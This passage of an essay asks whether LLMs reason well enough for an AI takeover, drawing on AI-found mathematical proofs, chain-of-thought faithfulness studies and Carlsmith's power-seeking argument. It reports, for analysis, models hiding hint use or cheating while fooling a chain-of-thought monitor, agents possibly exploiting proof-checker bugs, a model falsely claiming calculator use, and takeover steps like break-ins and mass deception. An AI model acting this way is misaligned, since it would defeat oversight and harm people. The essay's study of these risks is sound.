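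The researchers also found that puzzles needing the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, clustered together in the models' internal states, even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The models had therefore learned something more general than individual puzzles, although they often failed to apply it consistently. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, so the scores may not hold for the leading commercial models, and they did not compare the models with people on the new puzzles.

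### What a failed test can show

Many sceptics conclude more broadly from such results that benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, overstate general ability. Published questions end up in training data. Developers also work to raise their scores, so a score can improve without the underlying ability improving much. And a problem that requires intelligence from a person may not require it from a machine, as chess programs showed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, human experts outperformed other people most on the hardest questions. Early LLMs did about equally well on the hard and easy ones, so they were probably not answering the way experts do.

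This is a good reason not to infer general reasoning ability from a high score, but it also makes low scores less informative. Researchers who design adversarial tests look for problems that models get wrong, and 30 altered riddles are no more representative of reasoning in general than an exam is. The leaking of published questions into training data also doesn't explain successes on problems that had no published answer, such as new mathematical proofs.

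A failure shows that a system did not use an ability on that occasion. To show that it lacks the ability, a researcher must also rule out a misreading, a faulty question, a lack of time to reason and a slip in a long calculation. The tests described here rarely rule out all of these. Most used models that were already dated or had their reasoning turned off. In the one test that varied reasoning effort on a fairly recent model, nearly all the errors up to 1,024 names disappeared with enough effort. People also fail robustness tests, as Wason's card problem shows.

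The failures do support the weaker claim that LLMs reason unevenly, depending on a problem's content, wording and length. A user who sees a model solve one version of a problem cannot be sure that it will solve the next. A defender of the inability premise could adopt this weaker claim instead, but would then need a stronger necessity premise, that a takeover requires reasoning that works equally well on every kind of problem. The human record already counts against that stronger premise.

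## Whether models reach valid conclusions that are new

The result test is easiest to apply in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof step by step and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems.

### How a proof checker works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one in which someone, nearly always a computer, has checked every step against the fundamental rules of logic. Lean, which Harmonic uses to check its model's output, is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. The official textbook of Lean includes a proof that if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. Let h stand for a proof of "p and q". Lean works out what each expression proves from the parts inside it:

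| Expression | What it proves |
|---|---|
| h | p and q (given) |
| And.right h | q |
| And.left h | p |
| And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h) | q and p |

The last line proves the goal, so Lean accepts it. If the author had swapped the two halves, the expression would have proved "p and q", and Lean would have rejected it, even though "p and q" is obviously equivalent to the goal. Lean checks longer proofs in the same way.

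People still have to check the axioms and theorem statements given to Lean. An author can add a false axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) adds the axiom that 2 = 3 and then proves that 2 + 2 = 6 by replacing each 2 with a 3. An author can also state the wrong theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The version in his example looks right but allows zero, so it is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass the checker.

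Once people have ruled out such faults, a checked proof of an open problem shows that every step is valid and that the proof as a whole could not have been copied, because nobody had one. A checked proof of an old theorem shows only that the steps are valid. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. People had known a proof since the 1990s, so this work doesn't pass the result test.

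### From the Olympiad to an open problem

In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. Marcus and Ernest Davis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, wrote that successful mathematicians may list such a medal on their CVs all their lives. The problems were new to the models, which is evidence against simple memorisation, but the people who set them already had solutions, so the scores don't fully meet the result test.

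In May 2026 an OpenAI model met this standard by solving the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives about 6n, because points that were 5 units apart are then one unit apart. In the original grid, a point far from the edge has four points at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, since 5² = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4².

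Erdős used distances that occur in more and more ways as the grid grows, and reached about

n<sup>1 + c / log log n</sup>

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that this had to happen for every arrangement. The model proved that it does not. For some fixed δ greater than zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that 0.014 works.

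The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect kept this number system and let the grid grow, whereas the model kept a fixed limit on the size of the numbers and used ever larger number systems, whose members take more and more whole numbers to describe. These systems can contain many numbers of length 1. Adding one of them to a point gives another point exactly one unit away, so having many of them creates many pairs of points at that distance. It is hard to find an endless sequence of systems in which their count grows fast enough to make up for the points becoming sparser. The model found one using results from the 1960s in algebraic number theory.

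OpenAI (2026) says it ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether such models could contribute to research. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software to guide it through proof strategies. According to Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the model produced the mathematics in one shot. People then used Codex, another OpenAI system, to improve the writing.

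OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he was soon convinced that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote a shorter and more general version. The model had used several ordinary primes where Sawin saw that one was enough, and the group called this part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". Another team later formalized the proof in Lean. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version that assumes only two results from earlier work, which the team compared by hand with the original sources.

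### October and November 2026

In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. About 45 percent came with Lean code, but Buzzard warned that the code does not always cover the main result. Of 290 theorems with code, he counted about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI also published that proof in Lean.

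OpenAI's models found a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which was that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. OpenAI released the disproof on November 24, and the proof checker Lean has accepted it.

Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for more than 150 years. It implies that the number of primes up to x differs from a well-known estimate by at most roughly √x times the logarithm of x. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no ordinary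 paper because written versions exceeded 250,000 pages.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge at length. He says that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. At one point the argument needed a chain of constructions, and Claude suggested that the chain should have √X links for a sum of length X, which Alpöge thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". The work took months. The proof is a greater result than the unit distance proof, but Alpöge's contribution makes it weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

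The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Human experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

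The remaining worry was that the checker had a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. His own checker, which accepted the Riemann proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false one.

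### Physics without a proof checker

Most fields have no proof checker like Lean. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and let them use the tools a physicist would have. The problems were meant to be like those physicists meet in their work, so the benchmark did not exclude a problem just because agents could solve it. One agent got 49 of 50 calculations right.

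The problems were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers, and the result of a long calculation would be very hard to guess. However, the researchers marked only final answers, so an agent could have got full marks with a gap in its argument. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also marked the parts of each solution. They changed the conditions of published theories and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models completely solved between 19 and 74 percent of the 43 problems. Tools helped four of the five models, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted. Both studies support the claim that models can reach new and correct conclusions in physics, but the missing arguments in *PHYRD* are a reason not to assume that the argument behind a conclusion is complete.

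### Many attempts, few successes

A sceptic can reply that the public sees only the successes. Litt observes that the best mathematics AI had produced on its own came from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had produced a new result about a related function but no proof of the hypothesis.

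But selection alone cannot explain the successes. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, and each step has the same independent chance of being right. If that chance is 50 percent, the whole proof is right about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts, which is more than any computer could make. If it is 98 percent, the whole proof is right about once in 57 attempts. Real steps are not independent, and a model can go back and correct a mistake, but trying many times still only helps a system that already takes valid steps far more often than chance.

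To separate luck from ability, researchers would need the success rate on a set of problems chosen in advance, with every failure counted. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computing, but it chose that problem because a model had already solved it. Two facts make it seem less likely that models have solved only easy problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had put the unit distance problem on a top-ten list a month before the model solved it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

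Human mathematicians' published results are also selected from many attempts, and people don't conclude from the failed ones that mathematicians can't reason. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself without success, and journals rarely publish such attempts. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online, and readers found problems in it within hours.

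### Help from checking software

Subbarao Kambhampati and Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models often succeed because ordinary software guides them and verifies their output. If a model proposes steps almost at random and a checker rejects the bad ones, one might credit the checker with the logic. The direct test is to remove the checker and see how much the model still gets right.

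The unit distance proof comes close to this test. OpenAI used no special search software, and when Quanta Magazine asked whether Lean might have verified the results along the way, Sébastien Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Mathematicians checked the finished proof afterwards, so readers only have to trust his account of how the model found it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) shows what surrounding software can add. Its team of agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access and passed partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds, they had independently reached the central design of OpenAI's solution.

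Without a checker, mistakes can go unnoticed. OpenAI has retracted three of the October papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Three is a small share of roughly 400, but readers may not have found every mistake. Nobody could have trusted the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without a machine to check them, though it is unclear from the published account how many false steps Lean caught during the work.

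Mathematicians also rely on outside checks, from colleagues and referees to computers. Hales led a project that spent about 20 person-years turning the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, into a formal proof that a computer could check. A checker can show that a step is wrong, but someone still has to think of a better one, and in these cases a model did much of that work.

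### Combining known ideas

The most interesting objection, which the companion paper partly supports, is that the models only recombine what people have already discovered. Alon and colleagues write that the unit distance proof relies crucially on ideas they can trace to earlier papers, and Wood complains that the model's text did not properly credit that earlier work. She believes that the right experts, if brought together and asked to look for a counterexample, would have found one with a similar amount of work.

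Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests a way to measure how much was new. Imagine giving an expert a list of hints and asking how short the list could be. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2<sup>k</sup> + t

because a determined expert could try every possible list of k bits. With ten bits there are only 1,024 lists to try. For the unit distance problem, a first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which costs one bit, and a second would be to generalise Erdős's grid. Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. He thinks the 2010 proof that solved a closely related problem of Erdős's, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need a much longer one. He had at first misheard the news and believed that the model had proved the conjecture. When he learned that it had found a counterexample, he was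 relieved, since that seemed possible without a major new idea.

But a proof is not a copy just because the list of hints for it is short. Sawin explains that the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid, using a larger but fixed number system, gives exactly the old bound. Someone following the familiar pattern would have seen no sign that changing the number system could help. Tsimerman adds that the construction can be set up in many ways and is intimidating to carry through, even for someone who knows what is going on. A system that merely joined familiar passages together would probably have made mistakes in connecting them.

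Human proofs also combine known ideas, and every deduction draws out what its premises already imply. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in mathematics. Better evidence of originality would be a model that rediscovered major theorems after training only on texts written before them, or a proof that needed a long list of hints. The Riemann proof may be such a proof, since one number theorist said it draws on most of the field's work of the past 50 years, though some of its hints came from Alpöge.

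Recombination is also consistent with Kambhampati's view that the model works internally by approximate retrieval. But if "LLMs cannot reason logically" means that they cannot produce valid conclusions that were not already available, the unit distance proof alone refutes it.

### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Politics, deception and war have no proof checker. Kambhampati thinks this matters a great deal, because he credits much of the models' progress in mathematics and programming to training on automatic checks. Yudkowsky draws a more worrying conclusion from the same fact. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI.

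A model can attempt a proof a thousand times and learn each time whether it worked. It can't practise this way on a war, which happens only once, or on a political decision, whose results may take years to appear and then depend partly on luck. The reasoning also differs, because a proof starts from fixed axioms and a plan to seize power starts from guesses about what other people will do. A plotter may deduce correctly that the government will fall if the army stays in its barracks, and still lose because the army comes out. Deciding whether to believe that the army will stay there is reasoning in Harman's sense, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of that skill. OpenAI argues that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. That is plausible, but researchers in those fields can correct mistakes by running experiments.

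Many steps in a takeover attempt, however, would have quick and definite results. A break-in either gives access to a computer or fails, and a payment either arrives or doesn't. Even deception is partly testable, since a system can send different messages to thousands of people and count how many do what it asked. Developers can train systems for such tasks much as they do for mathematics, but nobody has a comparable way to train a system to hold a country after seizing it.

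## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A correct new proof passes the result test however the system arrived at it, but the process test depends on the steps that produced the answer. Reasoning models write text, called a chain of thought, that looks like such steps. When Quanta Magazine asked Melanie Mitchell what researchers know about this text, she said that it improves the answers, that it isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model, and that a lot of it is useless enough to remove. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that leads to the answer.

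### Dots instead of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the words of a chain of thought with a row of dots. They trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM, where the task is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Each column of digits is added separately, and only the last digit of each total counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both make 10, which counts as 0.

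On problems with twelve three-digit numbers, models that had to answer immediately scored 66 percent, close to guessing, while models that had dots between the question and the answer scored 100 percent. The dots contain no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. One position can add a pair of numbers, and the next layer can then look for a third number that completes the sum.

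The models learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples contained written chains that listed the sums of pairs. When trained with dots alone, they scored about 71 percent, no better than without dots. Dots also cannot replace steps that depend on one another. A transformer with dots stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, so dots probably would not help it follow the ball through an unlimited number of cup swaps, whereas written steps would.

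Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, were no more accurate with dots than without them. Some later models do improve with dots, without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Meaningless filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 percent.

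The researchers then used a method called the logit lens to look at what the models were computing at the dots. It translates a model's internal state partway through its layers into the words the model would predict from there. On the atomic number questions, one fact appeared at the early dots and the other at later ones, and their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but their sum did not.

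To check that the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied its stored state at the dots from one question to another. A typical question was Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the paired question added 93 to a different fact. Copying the state raised the answer to the first question from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second. In 13 percent of cases, the model gave that answer. The problems were short and tidy, but the model solved them through intermediate results while writing only dots.

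### Right answers after the wrong steps

Kambhampati's laboratory kept the written steps but removed their connection to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Between each maze and its solution, the training data contained a record of a standard search procedure called A*. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of moves so far to the number that would remain if there were no walls, and it explores the cell with the lowest total next. For example, a cell four moves from the start, and three columns and two rows from the goal, has a total of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

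Because A* has exact rules, a program can check every line of such a record. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with no records and another with records that belonged to different mazes. Each model saw 500,000 examples. On new mazes of the same type, they got these results:

| Text between maze and solution in training | Correct paths | Correct paths that came with a valid record |
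|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| Search record of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Search record of another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning on correct answers then raised the accuracy of the model with mismatched records to 99.5 percent, and that of the model with proper records to only 89.6 percent. A separate pair of models was trained on more open, cave-like mazes. In that pair, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model with proper records from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of its correct answers that came with a valid record fell from 81 to 43 percent.

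So text can help a model without being about the problem. The text still has to be present, since the model with no records nearly always failed, and consistent, since mixing proper and mismatched records in training lowered accuracy. This looks much like the result with dots. The models may be using the irrelevant text to do extra computation, but Valmeekam and colleagues did not examine the models' internal computation to check.

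The experiment is weaker evidence about models that learn from relevant text. A single illegal operation made a whole record invalid, so 97.7 percent is a high score, and on familiar mazes the model trained on proper records nearly always followed the procedure when it got the answer right. It did much worse on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. In one such test, accuracy fell to 16 percent for the longest searches, and only about half of the correct answers had valid records. These results are a good reason to doubt that the model had learned A* as a general method, but the models in the experiment were small and were trained only on mazes.

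### How many of the steps matter

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied models that solve ordinary mathematics problems in words. They slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought, made the model answer immediately, and measured how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step may matter only when the rest of the working is unreliable. The step's score is the average of the two effects:

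Score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they are not. The step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.04 and 0.30, which is 0.17. A step counts as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30 percent of those written by Nemotron3-Super-120B were decorative. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

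A low score does not prove that the model ignored the step. A careful reader who sees "7 × 8 = 57" in a student's notes will use 56 instead, so the error will not affect the answer even though the reader read the line. The researchers' other test avoids this problem by removing steps. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, so much of the text was padding, but it lost accuracy quickly without the highest-scoring steps.

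How much the written steps contribute to the answer also depends on whether the model already has it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tracked how each step changed a model's expected score. Normally at least one step made a lasting difference of 0.1 or more, but usually none did when the prompt contained a cue to the answer. The share of decorative steps may therefore be lower on problems that are really hard for the model.

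### Kambhampati and Bubeck on what the text is for

Kambhampati explains these results with his theory of approximate retrieval, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, writing a chain of thought is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. The words don't have to be an argument, or even make sense, as long as they bring up something useful.

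Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper that they presented at a major conference in 2026, suggest treating the text as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to supply for itself. A good addition satisfies

P(correct answer, given task and added text) > P(correct answer, given task alone)

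and nothing in this condition requires the added text to be readable. They point out that strings of gibberish can make a model ignore its safety training, so unreadable text can certainly change what a model does. They also describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone.

In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues are more careful than the title suggests. They accept that intermediate text improves performance and can sometimes have a meaning people understand. But they deny that anyone can rely on this meaning, and they recommend checking the solution instead.

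For some problems, such as the shell game with many swaps, describing the steps is easier than guessing the solution. One of Kambhampati's arguments therefore seems weak. He told Quanta Magazine that he doubts an LLM would describe its steps before giving a solution, because describing them is much harder than guessing.

OpenAI's Bubeck rejects this criticism. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told the magazine, and he invited sceptics to read the chain of thought behind the unit distance proof. But OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model, not the raw chain of thought. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also keep their raw chains of thought private, so outsiders cannot run the tests described above on them. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that reinforcement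 learning encourages models to write faithful chains of thought.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can also look for steps inside the network. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues), a detailed attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

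To find out, they built a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then graphed which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers tested it by changing the original model:

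- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features stayed active, but the model's answer was no longer a capital.
- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, because Dallas was still in the prompt when the answer changed to what follows from the altered intermediate step. The model did retrieve two facts, as Kambhampati could reply, but a person answering this question has to do the same, and the inference consists in using one fact to find the other. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was apparently using a memorised shortcut and a two-step inference at the same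 time, so it can be a mistake to ask which of the two produced an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Even in these cases, the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that an LLM can carry out a two-step inference internally, but leaves open how often LLMs do this and whether they can do it with twenty steps.

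### What later work found inside

Research on other models fits the Dallas result. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that early layers identify the linking item (Texas, in the Dallas example) and later layers use it to complete the inference. This order may also explain why models fail. If a network identifies Texas too late, the layers that could have looked up its capital have already run. Brauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which copying the internal state from a late layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66 percent of wrong answers.

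According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a similar mismatch between layers explains why a model that has learned two facts can fail to combine them in cases unlike its training. The failure may therefore come from where the network stores a result. Written steps help because a written word is available to every layer from the start of the next pass.

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method that looks for concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. For each word in the vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later, on average over a thousand prompts. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the patterns for "halfway" and "done" became active, though neither word was in the prompt or the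 output.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is evidence that an LLM's reasoning is more than its fluency. The method is approximate, though. It mainly finds concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are too noisy to interpret.

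### False explanations of real steps

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One path in the model produced an estimate near 92, while another computed that the sum must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The model had not used that method, but it had still reached the answer by combining intermediate results.

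The opposite also happens. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, the model claimed to have used a calculator and apparently guessed. In another version, the user suggested that the final result was 4, and the model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get there. It divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Set beside the results with dots, these cases show that the text and the process can vary separately:

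| Task | What the model wrote | What researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | A calculation | A matching calculation |
| 36 + 59 | The school method, described afterwards | An estimate combined with an exact last digit |
| Cosine of 23,423 | A claim to have used a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
| Sum of two remembered facts | Dots | Both facts, then their sum |

The studies of dots and mazes are evidence, as sceptics say, that a model's written steps may not explain its answer. But an unfaithful chain of thought is not evidence that the model took no steps, so sceptics go too far if they conclude that nothing inside the model could count as reasoning. Their opponents make a similar mistake when they treat a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof that the model reasoned that way.

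People also give false accounts of their own reasons, which doesn't show that they never reason. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its experiments, shoppers judged which of several identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice.

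The comparison with shoppers fits the addition example better than it fits a chain of thought. Shoppers explain a choice they have already made, but a model writes its chain of thought before the answer and can use what it has written. The chain of thought is therefore more like the written steps of a long division, where changing a digit usually changes the result. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that some steps in a chain of thought contribute to the answer and others only appear to.

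### Trust and prediction

Bubeck thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. That is reasonable when the concern is capability. A working plan to break into a bank is equally dangerous whether a model deduced it or pieced it together from old crime reports. Mitchell makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows exactly which associations it relies on, but biologists use its predictions.

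The process matters more for predicting what a system will do next. For example, someone who knew that Claude had sorted colours by their code numbers in a ConceptARC puzzle could predict mistakes that its score would not reveal. Mitchell wants models to be right for the right reasons because people could then trust them in fields where nobody can check the answer. If LLMs depend on approximate retrieval, their mistakes should be most common in situations unlike their training data, and an attempt to seize power would involve many such situations.

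Whether the written steps produce the answer also matters for catching a dangerous plan, because developers read chains of thought partly to look for signs of bad behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues consider it unwise to rely on this. In tests that Brauer and colleagues summarise, reasoning models that had used a hint often mentioned it less than 20 percent of the time. An agent's commands are easier to watch, because they have to be in a form that the tools can run. But someone may see a command too late to undo it.

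There are two reasons for more optimism. First, on simple tasks, Brauer and colleagues could recover between 82 and 94 percent of the hidden intermediate values from the model's internal state, so steps missing from the text may still be readable there. Second, a model probably cannot work out a long plan, in which each step depends on the last, by writing only dots, so it would have to write some of the plan down. Brauer and colleagues discuss work by Emmons and colleagues, which found that models struggle to evade a monitor without significant help when a task requires a chain of thought. However, developers could lose this advantage through training. Baker and colleagues found that when they strongly penalised a model for suspicious text, it could learn to keep cheating while writing a chain of thought that the monitor accepted.

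## Planning and knowing whether a step has worked

A system could reason well in the abstract and still fail to take over the world because it couldn't tell whether its plan was working. This is Walid Saba's main argument in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, where Aunt Edna represents ordinary people frightened by news about AI. He discusses GPT-4 and cites work from 2023, so he wrote the essay that year or later. At that time most people knew LLMs only as chatbots.

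### Saba's argument, premise by premise

Saba begins by separating danger from damage. Hurricanes do damage, and people can do harm with knives, but neither a hurricane nor a knife decides to hurt anyone. He then supposes that some entity, E, could decide to, and reasons as follows:

1. E has to devise a plan for reaching its harmful goal, G.
2. The plan has subgoals, g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, …, g<sub>n</sub>.
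3. Before E moves on to g<sub>2</sub>, it has to know that it has achieved g<sub>1</sub>.
4. To know that, E has to know what is true now that was not true before.
5. E cannot decide what is true and what is not.

So E cannot carry out the plan, and the supposition was wrong. Premises 1 to 4 are a version of the necessity premise in which "thinking" means planning. Premise 5, with E replaced by an LLM, is the inability premise. Saba also believes that LLMs lack the beliefs, desires and intentions that a harmful decision requires, but he is willing to set this aside. He says that even if an LLM could devise a plan, it could not determine that it was making progress.

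Much of this argument is sound. Someone who plans to win over the army and then seize the country would be foolish to march on the capital without finding out whether the army had agreed. A deliberate takeover against opposition would involve many such steps, and some would fail. But Premise 3 is a little too strong. Planners often move on when they are only fairly sure that a step has worked. A politician, for example, does not wait to learn whether she has won over one district before she campaigns in the next.

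### Carlsmith's conditions

People who worry about AI takeover also think that planning matters. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) makes nearly the same distinction as Saba between danger and damage. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. He thinks people could more easily contain the harm from an AI system that did not seek power, because it would not resist them. He put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10 percent.

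His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It has objectives, uses an internal model of how the world behaves to work out how to reach them, and acts on the result.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

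Carlsmith defines planning and strategic awareness by function. A planner uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by its objectives. He notes that people dispute whether even humans really do this. He requires only that a system do something close enough that others can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. It need not have an explicit formula for its goals or plan all the time, and it may consist of many parts that do not plan individually.

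The standard still excludes thermostats and forest fires, which do not plan. It also excludes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to choose moves. MuZero plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the game. An LLM that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count either, unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own.

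In 2021, Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. An LLM agent that breaks a task into steps, carries them out and changes course after a failure comes much closer to his definition of planning. Its strategic awareness is harder to judge. Carlsmith's test is whether a system could say, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A chatbot can discuss both questions at length, but he also requires that the system use such knowledge when it plans.

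Saba and Carlsmith therefore agree that a deliberate bid for power takes planning, but they disagree about how a planner must work internally. That disagreement affects how to test premise 5.

### Two things that "deciding what is true" can mean

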